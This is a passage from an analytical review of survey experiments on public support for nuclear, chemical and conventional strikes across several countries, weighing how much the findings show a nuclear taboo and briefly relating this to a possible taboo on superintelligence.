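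These choices are hard to describe as a calculation of costs and benefits. In one pair of versions, the strike reduced expected American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, and in another from 8,000 to zero. Both strikes save 8,000 soldiers, but fewer people supported the one that left 12,000 to die. Slovic and colleagues had predicted this from prospect theory, a model of decisions under risk in which each additional life counts for less as the total grows. The public's attitudes fit only loosely under "consequentialist", the term Press and colleagues use, because people respond to benefits for their own side but do not add up lives consistently.

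The other result comes from a later question that let everyone choose between the ground war, the bomb that would kill 100,000 people and the bomb that would kill 2 million. Among people first asked about the smaller bomb, total support for nuclear use barely changed, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. Among those first asked about the larger bomb, it rose from 27.6 to 40.0 percent. In that group, 169 people switched from the ground war to the smaller bomb, which one of them described as "kind of like a bargain".

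Participants were randomly assigned to start with one bomb or the other, and by this point both groups faced the same three options, so the eight-point gap between them must come from what they had read earlier. Someone who regards nuclear use as unthinkable would reject both bombs in either order. The 169 people who switched cannot have held a taboo, even though all of them had refused a nuclear strike a few minutes before. A single refusal in a survey is therefore weak evidence of a taboo.

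### Who supports the strikes

Republicans have been considerably more willing than Democrats to use nuclear weapons in every American study with the Iran scenario. In 2024, 43.5 percent of Republicans and 20.6 percent of Democrats preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 people. For the strike that would kill 2 million, the figures were 38.5 and 17.1 percent.

Slovic and colleagues attribute most of this difference to punitiveness, a readiness to see people suffer for wrongdoing. Earlier studies had found that supporters of harsh domestic policies, such as the death penalty, were also more willing to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 survey measured punitiveness with eight questions. Respondents who gave five or more punitive answers were almost five times as likely to prefer a nuclear strike as those who gave none or one. Among these more punitive respondents, support for the smaller strike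 was almost identical in the two parties, at 46.7 percent of Democrats and 46.9 percent of Republicans.

This does not establish that punitiveness explains the party difference. The eight questions include some on gun rights, abortion, closing the southern border and removing Confederate monuments, all issues that divide the parties. Controlling for the answers is therefore close to controlling for party, and the difference would shrink even if a wish to punish had nothing to do with it. Only 13 Republicans in each half of the sample scored low on the index, too few for a useful comparison with Democrats. There is stronger evidence that punitiveness is linked to support for nuclear use, since respondents who chose the larger bomb often wrote that they wanted to punish Iran or denied that it had any innocent civilians.

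The findings on gender surprised the researchers. Sagan and Valentino found in 2017 that women were as willing as men to use nuclear weapons or kill civilians, and in some cases more willing. In 2024 women supported the strikes more than men did at every stated number of American deaths, although women more often described their preference as slight. Slovic and colleagues think women were more concerned to protect the troops, and they cite the version that gave no number of American deaths, in which men were more willing to strike. But the gap in that version was only about two points for the smaller strike and five for the larger. With around 100 men and 100 women in each group, differences that small could easily arise by chance.

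### North Korea

In *What Do Americans Really Think about Conflict with Nuclear North Korea?*, Haworth, Sagan and Valentino (2019) asked about a war that the United States would start, whereas in the Iran scenario the other side starts it. Their survey of 3,000 Americans, run with the polling firm YouGov, described a North Korean test of a long-range missile and a US government considering how to respond. Some respondents read about a preventive strike with conventional weapons and others about a nuclear one. The political science blog Duck of Minerva reports that the versions also gave different odds of civilian deaths in the two Koreas, with death tolls from 15,000 to 1.5 million.

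Most respondents did not want a strike on North Korea, whether conventional or nuclear. About a third would have supported a nuclear one. Koch and Wells (2019) call that share "shocking" in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences*. The type of weapon hardly mattered to many of the people who favoured attacking. Haworth and colleagues, quoted in Hot Air's *One-third of Americans would support a preemptive nuclear strike on North Korea* (2019), write that support among this group did not fall significantly when the strike was nuclear and would probably kill a million North Korean civilians.

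Most people rejected the nuclear strike, but most also rejected a conventional one, which suggests that they were opposed to starting a war. If a taboo on nuclear weapons had held them back, the conventional strike should have been much more popular. Their refusal therefore doesn't show that the taboo is stronger than the Iran experiments suggested. The hawks' indifference to the weapon is evidence against a taboo, though with 3,000 people spread over many versions, the experiment could have missed a drop in support of several percentage points.

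Sagan had warned in 2017 against applying the Iran findings to North Korea. North Korea has nuclear weapons and could retaliate against South Korea, Japan and the roughly 28,000 American troops stationed in the region. The Iran scenario also included an attack to avenge and an invasion already under way. Hostility towards the country cannot explain the lower support, because Americans disliked North Korea more than Iran. In Pew surveys cited by Washington Monthly, 61 percent had a very unfavourable view of North Korea in 2017, against 48 percent for Iran in 2015.

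The date of the survey may also have affected the answers. 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019) asks whether the results would have been different at the height of the threats between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un in 2017, or after their friendly meeting in June 2019. As evidence that opinion changes quickly, it cites a survey by South Korea's Asan Institute, in which Kim's likability rose to a record 4.06 points after the Singapore summit in June 2018, after staying only slightly above 1 since 2013. That survey measured South Koreans' views of a foreign leader, so it does not show that American support for a strike would change as much. It does suggest that the figure of one third reflects opinion in 2019 rather than a fixed level of support.

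### From rising support to a weak taboo

Sagan, Valentino and their co-authors infer the taboo's weakness mainly from the fact that support for nuclear use rises with its benefits, which should not happen under a taboo. The inference is sound for the public as a whole, but average support can rise even if many individuals never change their views.

A simple model shows how much the rise can establish. Suppose that a share *a* of the public would choose the nuclear strike even with almost nothing to gain, a share *t* would refuse it whatever the gain, and a share *m* would switch from refusal to support at some level of gain. Let F(b) be the fraction of these switchers who have already switched when the gain is b. The share choosing the strike is then

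S(b) = a + m × F(b), where a + m + t = 1.

If support S rises with the gain *b*, then *m*, the share of people who weigh benefits, must be larger than zero. The share with a taboo, *t*, remains unknown, but it cannot exceed 1 − S(b) at any gain the researchers tested. In the 2017 study, 59 percent would have approved of killing 2 million people with a nuclear weapon, so at most 41 percent could have held a taboo. In 2024, half of the respondents still refused the smaller strike with 40,000 soldiers at risk, and 64 percent refused the larger one.

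The true share is probably well below these ceilings, because people can refuse for other reasons. Those who chose the ground war in 2024 often wrote that killing civilians was wrong even to save American lives, or that using nuclear weapons would encourage other countries to do the same. Someone who finds nuclear use unthinkable should at least strongly prefer the alternative, but with 40,000 soldiers at risk, only 18 percent strongly preferred the ground war to the smaller strike and 25 percent to the larger one. In Sagan and Sinclair's Hiroshima survey, about a fifth of the sample still refused nuclear weapons after being reminded of the consequences of refusal. None of these figures measures a taboo directly, but they suggest perhaps a fifth to a quarter of Americans treat nuclear use as unthinkable when the alternative has severe consequences.

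Under the conditional version of the taboo, it may give way in an emergency such as the deaths of 40,000 soldiers. This accounts for the respondents who switched at the highest numbers, but not for the fifth who would have destroyed a city to save 100 soldiers in a war that the United States was going to win anyway, or for those in 2013 who preferred a nuclear strike that was no more likely to succeed than a conventional one.

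These experiments do not show that most Americans want to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 about 70 percent of the choices were for continuing the ground war, and in 2019 most respondents opposed attacking North Korea at all. Polls that ask about general policy find even less support for nuclear use. In a 2016 YouGov/HuffPost poll, 50 percent said the United States should use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, and another 17 percent said it should never use them. Tannenwald told Washington Monthly that pollsters have not found a majority for first use since the mid-1950s, but she called the Iran findings "disturbing" and said that people seem "quite willing" in a crisis. Most people endorse a general rule against first use in peacetime, but many abandon it when soldiers' lives are at stake. This pattern fits T. V. Paul's description of a tradition better than Tannenwald's description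 of a taboo.

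## The same questions put to other publics

All the respondents in these experiments were Americans, citizens of the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war. Some scholars have treated their answers as an exception and expected other Western publics to have internalized the nuclear taboo more fully.

### Britain, France and Israel

Dill, Sagan and Valentino tested that expectation in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), a survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons, followed by the French and the Americans, who were about equally willing. The British were consistently the least willing to use them or to target civilians. In all four countries a majority, or close to one, supported using nuclear weapons when they worked better than conventional ones, and support fell as expected civilian deaths rose.

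Dill and colleagues conclude that categorical prohibitions have little effect on public opinion in any of these countries. Support falls as civilian deaths rise, which shows that people care about foreign lives, but someone who accepts a strike that kills few civilians and rejects one that kills many is weighing consequences rather than obeying a rule. As in the American experiments, though, the averages may hide a minority who would reject a strike whatever the gain, and that minority could be larger in Britain than elsewhere.

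The same traits help explain who supports nuclear use in the four countries. Support was higher among people who valued compatriots' lives above those of foreign civilians and among people who were more retributive, a trait close to the punitiveness that Slovic and colleagues measured among Americans.

### An Israeli experiment on fear

Horschig (2021), in *An Illusional Nuclear Taboo*, describes a separate survey in which 1,022 Israelis read a mock newspaper article. In the article, Iran could now hit Israel with a nuclear weapon, and Israel was considering a strike that was expected to destroy that capability. About 54 percent approved of a nuclear first strike, 35 percent opposed it and the rest took no side.

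Horschig mainly wanted to know how fear affects such answers. Terror management theory, from social psychology, holds that people who have just thought about their own death defend their group and its beliefs more aggressively. Before reading the article, one group of respondents wrote a few lines about how the thought of dying made them feel, while a control group wrote about food. The odds of a more approving answer were about 1.7 times as high in the group that had written about death. That estimate uses only the 265 people who passed the attention checks, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.6, so the true effect could be small.

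Even a slight effect would be hard to reconcile with the theory of a taboo, because someone who finds nuclear use unthinkable shouldn't change their mind after writing about death. The exercise gives respondents no information about Iran or about what a strike would achieve, so any support it added did not come from a judgement of military usefulness.

The article changed answers as well. Horschig asked respondents about nuclear use before and after they saw it. Among those who had written about death, average approval rose from 2.5 to 3.5 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral. Approval also rose in the control group, and both groups judged the strike more moral than before.

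The 54 percent figure is probably a little high for Israel as a whole. Arab citizens make up about a fifth of the population but only about a tenth of the sample, and the odds of approving were at least six times as high among Jewish respondents. It is also unclear whether Israelis or Americans are more hawkish on these questions. In a parallel survey reported in the dissertation, only 10.2 percent of Americans supported a nuclear first strike, but Horschig writes in *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* that Americans showed similar support to Israelis when they faced an existential threat. The low figure may come from a question asked without the threatening article.

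### When a foreign country uses the weapon

Foreign public opinion is supposed to help enforce the taboo, alongside leaders' consciences and public opinion at home. Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collects examples of American officials worrying about foreign opinion. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, said that using nuclear weapons over Berlin "would surely cost us our allies". A report that the US government commissioned during the Vietnam War warned that Japan might abandon its treaty obligations. If foreign publics would approve of nuclear use, these officials held back because of a mistaken belief.

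In *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024), Schwartz reused the American vignettes about the terrorist laboratory and the war with Iran but changed the country that uses the bomb. In his versions, the laboratory belonged to the Islamic State, and the strike on it had already killed 1,000 civilians. The bombing in Iran would kill 100,000. He ran three online surveys in 2021, two of Americans and one of Indians. The table shows the share who approved of the nuclear strike.

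| Respondents and scenario | By their own country | By an ally or partner | By another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, laboratory | 53.8% | France 54.3% | Pakistan 43.6%, Russia 39.7% |
| Americans, war with Iran | 53.7% | Israel 48.9% | Not tested |
| Indians, laboratory | 55.7% | United States 54.5% | Pakistan about 37% |

When a foreign country used the weapon, approval ranged from 37 to 54 percent. Approval was not significantly lower when an ally or partner carried out the strike than when people's own government did. Schwartz had preregistered a prediction that people would judge partners more harshly. He now attributes the result to loyalty to a group that includes friendly countries, whose violence people may regard as a moral act of protection. Of the Americans who thought the strike on the laboratory was ethical, 89 percent approved of it.

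Only about 200 to 450 people read each version, so "no significant difference" does not rule out a real one. For France, the true gap could be nearly ten points in either direction. When the three comparisons are combined, with more weight on the more precise ones, approval of a strike by one's own country is about 3 points higher than approval of a strike by a partner, with a 95 percent interval from −2 to 7. The surveys could therefore have missed slightly greater disapproval of an ally's strike, but not the revulsion that Dulles feared.

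Americans were clearly harsher on Russia, but a fourth experiment suggests that the nuclear weapon had little to do with it. Schwartz told the laboratory story again to about 900 Americans, varying both the attacker and the weapon. Approval of an American strike was 72.8 percent with conventional weapons and 62.9 percent with nuclear ones. Approval of a Russian strike was about 49 percent with conventional weapons and 47 percent with nuclear ones. Using a nuclear weapon thus lowered approval by about ten points for the United States and two for Russia, though the difference between those two drops could be due to chance. An unfriendly public that already condemns a country for attacking condemns it only slightly more for using a nuclear weapon.

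A norm that relies on outsiders to punish violations needs people who will condemn their friends for breaking it, and condemn their enemies for the act itself rather than for being enemies. Many people in these experiments did neither. A taboo on superintelligence would also need people willing to do both.

The experiments do not settle how foreigners would react to American nuclear use. The Indian experiment is the only one in which foreigners judged the United States, and Indians are among the publics least troubled by nuclear use. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. Schwartz chose such targets so that fear of retaliation would not affect the answers, and he expects that support would be lower against a nuclear-armed country. The results of an earlier experiment by Lauren Sukin, which he cites, are consistent with that expectation. Majorities in the United States and South Korea opposed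 using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even when those countries had threatened to use theirs.

As in the earlier American experiments, fewer people preferred a nuclear strike than approved of one. In the Iran scenario, 40.1 percent of Americans preferred an American nuclear strike to continuing the ground war, and only about a third preferred it to withdrawing all troops before Iran surrendered. Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, accepts that part of the public has "real atomic aversion", since many people still opposed nuclear use. Leaders may also keep expecting an outcry abroad regardless of the survey results, and that expectation alone could restrain them.

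### Russia before and after the invasion of Ukraine

Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco's first experiment presented Russians with a war against NATO in the Baltics, in which NATO could retaliate. According to Schwartz's summary, Russians were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one. This is evidence of an aversion to nuclear weapons, but people who only feared nuclear retaliation would have answered the same way.

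After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian officials made nuclear threats and members of the elite called for nuclear strikes, which could have weakened this aversion. Smetana and Onderco then repeated the survey with a representative sample of Russians and published the results in 2025. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*, approval of using nuclear weapons against NATO had not changed significantly since before the invasion.

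Smetana and Onderco think that years of threats may have made nuclear use seem more normal to Russians while the war made them more worried about NATO's retaliation, so that the two changes cancelled each other out. If so, the aversion depends partly on fear, and support for nuclear use could rise if Russians came to think that NATO would not respond. Stable overall support is also compatible with the threats having changed few minds, which would suggest a sturdier norm.

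The second study also compared a conflict in the Baltics with one against Ukraine over Crimea. Peace Research Center Prague reports similar levels of disapproval in the two cases. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russians who objected only because they feared nuclear retaliation should have disapproved less in the Crimea case. Some may have expected NATO to respond on Ukraine's behalf, which would explain the similarity without a norm against nuclear use. Even so, the result is some of the better evidence that aversion to nuclear use does not depend entirely on whether the opponent can retaliate.

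The Russian respondents' disapproval of nuclear strikes is probably genuine. Many Russians may hesitate to tell a pollster what they think in wartime, but prominent Russians were calling for such strikes, so a respondent anxious to seem loyal would be more likely to exaggerate support than opposition.

### Banning the bomb and wanting to build it

*Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, by Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, reports a June 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, including several where academics had rarely or never asked the public about nuclear weapons. The survey did not randomly vary its questions, so it shows which opinions go together but not what causes them.

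Support for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the survey described as a ban on all nuclear weapons, ranged from about 68 to 85 percent across the 24 countries. It was almost as high in countries that the United States has promised to defend with nuclear weapons (75 percent) as in other countries without nuclear weapons (77 percent). Yet in eight countries, a majority would also approve if their government built nuclear weapons or, in India's case, added to its arsenal. In Egypt 85 percent would approve, and since at least 68 percent also supported the ban, more than half of Egyptians must have held both views.

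These views can be reconciled, because a person may want nobody to have nuclear weapons but want their own country to have them for as long as its enemies do. The treaty question is about every country giving them up, while the question about building them is about what one country should do when others still have theirs. People could take the same position on superintelligence, favouring a worldwide ban but opposing restraint by their own country alone.

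Sukin and colleagues measure the overlap with two scores, each based on three questions. The deterrence score counts respondents' approval of an American nuclear response to a nuclear attack on an ally, approval of the same response to a conventional attack, and approval of their own country building nuclear weapons. The disarmament score counts support for the treaty, support for a smaller American arsenal, and strong disagreement that using nuclear weapons can be morally justified. In every country, most respondents scored at least one point on both scores.

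Some of this overlap involves no conflict. Someone who supports the treaty but would answer a nuclear attack with a nuclear strike gets a point on each score, although the taboo Tannenwald describes covers only first use. The question about a conventional attack is a better test, because a nuclear response to it would be first use. Overall, 53 percent approved of such a response.

Far more people rejected nuclear use in principle. When Sukin and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed that using nuclear weapons can be morally justified, 45 percent strongly disagreed and another 20 percent somewhat disagreed. These totals imply that at least a sixth of respondents approved of first use to defend an ally while disagreeing that nuclear use can be morally justified. But all of those who strongly disagreed could have opposed first use, so the totals alone do not show that people with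 firm moral objections abandon them.

The answers about defending an ally also cover foreign reactions more broadly than the Indian experiment does. Among the 20 publics for which Sukin and colleagues report results, approval of an American nuclear response to a conventional attack ranged from 30 to 67 percent. Most people would therefore support the United States in some countries and oppose it in others. But the question did not specify a target or death toll, and real casualties would probably lower approval.

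### Threats, treaties and national differences

The share of people who reject nuclear use on moral grounds varies widely between countries. The table lists some of the figures from Sukin and colleagues, from lowest to highest.

| Country | Strongly disagree that nuclear use can be morally justified | Approve of their government building (more) nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| India | 25% | 75% |
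| Indonesia | 26% | 62% |
| Nigeria | 27% | 56% |
| Saudi Arabia | 31% | 79% |
| Taiwan | 35% | 60% |
| France | 36% | 39% |
| United States | 38% | 34% |
| Britain | 44% | 36% |
| South Korea | 50% | 69% |
| Mexico | 61% | 41% |

In the 24-country survey, as in the experiment by Dill and colleagues, the French and Americans respond similarly and the British object more. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so their agreement makes it more likely that the British really are more averse. Americans are towards the permissive end of the 24 countries, though much less permissive than Indians.

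The threats a country faces seem to explain some of the differences. Taiwan faces a threat from a nuclear-armed China, and Egypt and Saudi Arabia face nuclear threats in their region. Opinion can also change a lot within one country. In Israeli polls that Horschig collected, the share of Israeli Jews who thought nuclear use justified "under certain circumstances" rose from 36 percent in 1986 to 52 percent in 1988. It reached 88 percent in 1991, the year Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities, and fell to 67 percent by 1993. A few polls can't prove that the missiles caused the peak, but opinion should be steadier than this if people have internalized a norm against nuclear use.

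Threat does not fully explain how publics differ, however. South Koreans live next to a hostile nuclear power, and half of them strongly disagree that nuclear use can be moral, although 69 percent would approve of building nuclear weapons. Indonesia and Nigeria face no comparable danger and have both ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but barely a quarter of their people strongly reject nuclear use. A government's ratification of the treaty is therefore a poor guide to whether its public rejects nuclear use.

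The evidence on China conflicts. Schwartz lists China among the countries where experiments found majority or near-majority public support for nuclear use, while Horschig writes that Chinese citizens strongly oppose it under any circumstances. In the 24-country survey, only 28 percent of Chinese respondents strongly disagreed that nuclear use can be morally justified, which fits better with Schwartz's account. But people can reject a strike for practical reasons without thinking it immoral, so that figure doesn't show which account is right.

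No public in the 24-country survey came close to unanimous moral rejection, and the highest figure was 70 percent, in Slovakia. Other wordings produce higher numbers. In a March 2022 poll that Horschig cites, 85 percent of Central and Eastern Europeans said that no situation would morally justify using nuclear weapons. But in all 20 countries for which Sukin and colleagues report answers about defending an ally, a majority approved of American nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack.

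It is less certain that people everywhere become more willing to use nuclear weapons as the benefits grow. The four-country experiment found this in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. The Indian experiment changed only the attacker, and the 24-country survey did not vary the benefits either. Indians' high approval shows that many of them do not treat nuclear use as unthinkable, but not how much a larger military advantage would change their answers.

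## Experiments that compare nuclear, chemical and other weapons

Even when a vignette gives the same death toll for a nuclear and a conventional strike, respondents may not believe it and may reject the nuclear strike because they expect it to do more harm. Adding chemical weapons makes a better test possible, because they usually kill far fewer people than nuclear weapons, so respondents who cared only about the number of deaths would prefer them. If respondents reject the weapon they expect to kill fewer people, something other than the number of deaths must be influencing them.

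### Gas and moral values

Smetana and Vranka (2021) ran two survey experiments in *How moral foundations shape public approval of nuclear, chemical, and conventional strikes*. In a scenario about striking terrorists at the risk of killing civilians, respondents liked a low-yield nuclear strike less than a massive conventional one, and a limited chemical strike least of all.

Smetana and Vranka also examined which moral values go with approval, using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Psychologists call the last three "binding" foundations. Rathbun and Stein (2020) argue in *Greater Goods* that such values, and the belief that wrongs deserve to be repaid, shape attitudes to nuclear weapons but do not work as strict rules that apply whatever the outcome. A person can therefore have a moral view of nuclear use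 without holding a taboo.

Smetana and Vranka found that the overall relationship between moral values and approval was the same for all three weapons. Moral values therefore help explain who approves of military strikes in general, but not why gas is the least popular way to carry them out. The theory suggests that people who care about sanctity should recoil from gas more than from explosives, because they worry about contamination. Sanctity could still play this special role, since detecting a difference between two relationships takes many more respondents than detecting either one. The binding values did affect how strongly people reacted to deaths on their own side.

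In a talk on the preliminary results, Smetana said that advocates of disarmament cannot change people's moral foundations but could persuade more people by framing arguments to suit different foundations, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Morality and Public Attitudes to Nuclear and Chemical Weapons* (2020).

### One war, three weapons

Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023), in *The lesser evil?*, tested the dislike of chemical weapons with 2,350 Americans and Britons, of whom 2,138 passed the attention checks. In their scenario, North Korea has invaded South Korea, and a coalition led by the United States and Britain has driven its army back and is now fighting its way north with heavy losses. Air strikes have already destroyed North Korea's nuclear and chemical weapons, so it cannot retaliate with either. The coalition's commander proposes bombing the North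 Korean army into surrender with conventional, nuclear or chemical weapons, depending on the version of the scenario.

Each respondent read about only one weapon. About 43 percent approved of the conventional campaign, 21 percent of the nuclear strike and 14 percent of the chemical strike. With roughly 700 people per weapon, the seven-point gap between nuclear and chemical has a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 11 points, so it is fairly certain that the nuclear strike had more support, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Approval followed the same order in the United States and Britain, though a smaller share of Britons approved of the nuclear and chemical strikes.

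Some vignettes gave a range of civilian deaths, the lowest starting at 25,000 and the highest ending at 160,000, while others gave no number. Approval did not differ significantly between them. When Smetana and colleagues asked respondents to estimate the deaths themselves, those who had read about the nuclear strike gave higher figures than those who had read about the chemical one. Respondents were therefore more averse to the chemical weapon even though they thought it would kill fewer civilians, which is hard to explain if their aversion depended on the number of deaths.

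A general reluctance to use force does not explain the results either. Older respondents were somewhat more willing than younger ones to approve of conventional bombing but less willing to approve of nuclear or chemical strikes, so their objection must have been to nuclear and chemical weapons in particular.

### Stigma by association

To find out why people dislike chemical weapons more than nuclear ones, Smetana and colleagues asked another 596 Americans and Britons to compare the two in a similar war scenario. Most thought that a nuclear and a chemical strike would be equally unethical and barbaric and would cause about the same suffering. Among those who saw a difference in the legal and diplomatic consequences, more chose the nuclear strike than the chemical one as the graver breach of international law, the one allies would condemn more and the one that would set the more dangerous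 precedent.

These answers weaken two explanations for respondents' greater dislike of gas. The law does treat chemical weapons more strictly, but respondents didn't think so, which means that respect for the law as they understood it cannot explain the dislike. The second explanation is worry about precedent, the prudential reason that Press and colleagues found behind much opposition to nuclear use, but here that worry is a reason to prefer gas.

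The weapons differed much more in who respondents associated them with. More than twice as many respondents associated "rogue states" with chemical weapons as with nuclear weapons, and a majority linked terrorists more closely to chemical weapons. Sixty percent associated modern, powerful countries more with nuclear weapons, and only 6 percent associated them more with chemical weapons. Smetana and colleagues suggest that people reject chemical weapons partly because using them would conflict with their idea of what sort of country they live in. On this account, the stigma comes as much from the weapons' disreputable users as from their effects on victims.

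The evidence for that explanation is indirect. Different people answered the two surveys, so nobody knows whether those who connect gas with terrorists are the ones who most oppose using it. People may also associate gas with rogue states because they already think it vile. In a stronger test, researchers would tell randomly chosen groups of respondents about different past users of a weapon, then ask whether their own country should use it.

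Dread is another possible explanation. According to Smetana and colleagues, an earlier survey asked people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel which way of being killed was the most terrifying, and in all four countries more people chose nerve gas than a nuclear bomb. Many respondents had probably seen footage of chemical attacks in Syria a few years before, while the images they had seen of nuclear war were black-and-white photographs from 1945. Part of the gap could also come from people who approve of using gas but conceal it, which *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (Blair, Chu and Schwartz, 2022) examines.

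### How a conjoint experiment works

The studies above changed one or two details of a story at a time. A conjoint experiment randomly varies many features of an option at once and has each respondent judge several options. Because the features vary independently, a researcher can estimate the effect of each one by averaging over the others.

Suppose that a survey describes strikes with only two features, the weapon and the number of deaths, and that the four possible combinations receive these invented approval rates:

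| | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional strike | 60% | 40% |
| Gas strike | 35% | 25% |

Conventional strikes average 50 percent approval and gas strikes 30 percent, so the effect of using gas is −20 points. Strikes that kill 100 people average 47.5 percent and those that kill 1,000 average 32.5 percent, so the effect of the higher toll is −15 points. Researchers call such a figure an average marginal component effect. With equal numbers of respondents in every cell, it can be written as

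effect of gas = ½ × [(35 − 60) + (25 − 40)] = −20 points.

The average effect of −20 points combines a 25-point drop in approval for using gas when few people die with a 15-point drop when many do. It also doesn't show how the effect varies between people. It could mean that a fifth of the public rejects every gas strike it would otherwise accept, which would suggest a taboo held by a minority. Or it could mean that many people are a little less likely to accept one, which would suggest a widespread but mild dislike.

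The relative importance of the features depends on the values the researcher picks. If the higher toll in the example were 100,000 deaths, it would probably have a larger effect than gas. Comparing individual cells avoids this problem. In the example, 35 percent approve of a gas strike that kills 100 people, while 40 percent approve of a conventional strike that kills 1,000. If respondents cared only about the death toll, more of them would approve of the gas strike.

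### Six weapons and a munitions factory

Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, used this method with 1,046 Americans in January 2023. In the scenario, Japan is fighting China or Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and the United States is considering a strike on a factory that makes weapons for enemy warships. Four features varied:

- the enemy, China or Russia
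- the weapon, which could be cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear
- the chance of destroying the factory, 65 or 95 percent
- the number of people killed, described as "some", "many" or "a massive amount"

All respondents first read a short summary of each weapon. They then saw ten pairs of strikes, rated their approval of each strike from 1 to 5, and chose one strike from each pair.

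With the other features held constant, using a nuclear weapon instead of a conventional one lowered approval by 0.91 points. Biological weapons lowered it by 0.76, chemical weapons by 0.73 and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, by 0.24. Approval was slightly higher for cyber attacks than for conventional strikes, but the difference could be due to chance. Approval was about the same whether the enemy was China or Russia.

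Allison and colleagues conclude that the number of casualties mattered most to respondents and the type of weapon came second. Respondents' own accounts support this ranking, since 71.4 percent called the number of casualties very important and 57.6 percent said the same of the weapon. Their approval ratings don't support it, because going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowered approval by 0.57 points, less than going from a conventional weapon to any of the three weapons of mass destruction. "Some" and "massive" have no fixed meaning, so either ranking might change with other death tolls. Still, respondents may have given the weapon's name more weight than they realised or were willing to admit.

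The next table gives the average approval for a strike on Russia with a 65 percent chance of success, calculated from Allison and colleagues' statistical model.

| Weapon | Kills "some" | Kills "many" | Kills "a massive amount" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Conventional | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Cluster | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Chemical | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Biological | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
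| Nuclear | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

In the invented example, a nuclear strike that kills "some" people gets less approval than a conventional strike that kills "a massive amount", which suggests that the type of weapon matters apart from the number of deaths. This evidence is weaker than the chemical result from the North Korea scenario, because stating the death toll doesn't control what respondents expect. They may have doubted that a nuclear attack on a factory could kill only "some" people, or thought about fallout and a wider war.

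Deaths also make less difference to approval when the weapon is nuclear. From the first column to the last, approval drops by 0.7 points for conventional weapons and 0.3 for nuclear ones. Similarly, raising the chance of success from 65 to 95 percent adds 0.27 points of approval for a conventional strike but only about 0.15 for a nuclear one. Allison and colleagues explain in *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, written for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, that people weigh outcomes through prior beliefs about which kinds of force are acceptable. I think a simpler explanation could account for much of this. Ratings of nuclear strikes are already close to the bottom of the scale, and a respondent who has chosen "strongly disapprove" cannot go lower when the death toll rises.

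The choices between pairs show how much military advantage people would give up to avoid a nuclear strike. When a nuclear strike had a 95 percent chance of success and a non-nuclear strike had a 65 percent chance, respondents chose the non-nuclear one 76 percent of the time. The nuclear strike was much more popular in the Al Qaeda experiment, though the widest gap in reliability there was larger. The non-nuclear strikes in the new experiment included chemical and biological weapons, so the share who preferred conventional weapons to nuclear ones was probably higher than 76 percent.

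Several differences could explain why nuclear weapons received so much less support than in the earlier American experiments. Allison and colleagues offered a wide range of other weapons, and no American soldiers would die if the strike failed. China and Russia can also strike back with nuclear weapons, which Al Qaeda and Iran could not. The result shows that public support for nuclear use can be low when there are decent alternatives, but it does not refute the finding that many people accept nuclear use when the alternative is a costly ground war.

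### Which weapon people dislike more

The two main studies had different results for which weapon people dislike most. British and American respondents in 2021 disliked chemical weapons more than nuclear weapons, while American respondents in 2023 disliked nuclear weapons more. The studies also differ in several aspects of their design.

| | Smetana and colleagues | Allison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
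| Fieldwork | April and May 2021 | January 2023 |
| Enemy | North Korea, its nuclear and chemical weapons already destroyed | China or Russia, both nuclear-armed |
| Target | An army resisting an invasion | A munitions factory |
| Deaths | A numerical range, or none given | "Some", "many" or "a massive amount" |
| Strikes judged by each person | One | Twenty, in pairs |

Differences between the samples are unlikely to explain the different results. Both teams recruited through Prolific, and the American half of the 2021 sample, taken alone, also disliked gas more.

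Allison and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the association between gas and rogue states, which they say their own survey did not bring to mind. This is possible, but Smetana and colleagues also did not ask about rogue states in their main experiment, only in the later survey of different respondents. At most, a war against North Korea may have made people think of rogue states unprompted.

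Fear of nuclear retaliation fits the facts better. North Korea could not retaliate with nuclear weapons in the first study, while China and Russia could in the second. Allison and colleagues doubt that retaliation matters much, because about 87 percent of respondents expected a significant counterattack after a conventional strike and nearly 88 percent after a chemical one. Respondents also thought a biological attack somewhat more likely than a nuclear one to provoke retaliation. But the study did not ask how severe the retaliation would be, and a person who expects China to retaliate either way still has good reason to prefer that it use conventional missiles.

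The format of the questions may matter as well. Someone who reads about a single gas attack reacts to whatever dread or disgust gas arouses, while someone who compares twenty strikes can judge gas against nuclear weapons and may be more likely to think about scale. The follow-up survey by Smetana and colleagues offers some support for this. The extra aversion to gas appeared when people judged one weapon alone. When respondents compared the two weapons side by side, most called them equally bad, and those who saw a difference in the legal and diplomatic consequences more often thought nuclear use worse.

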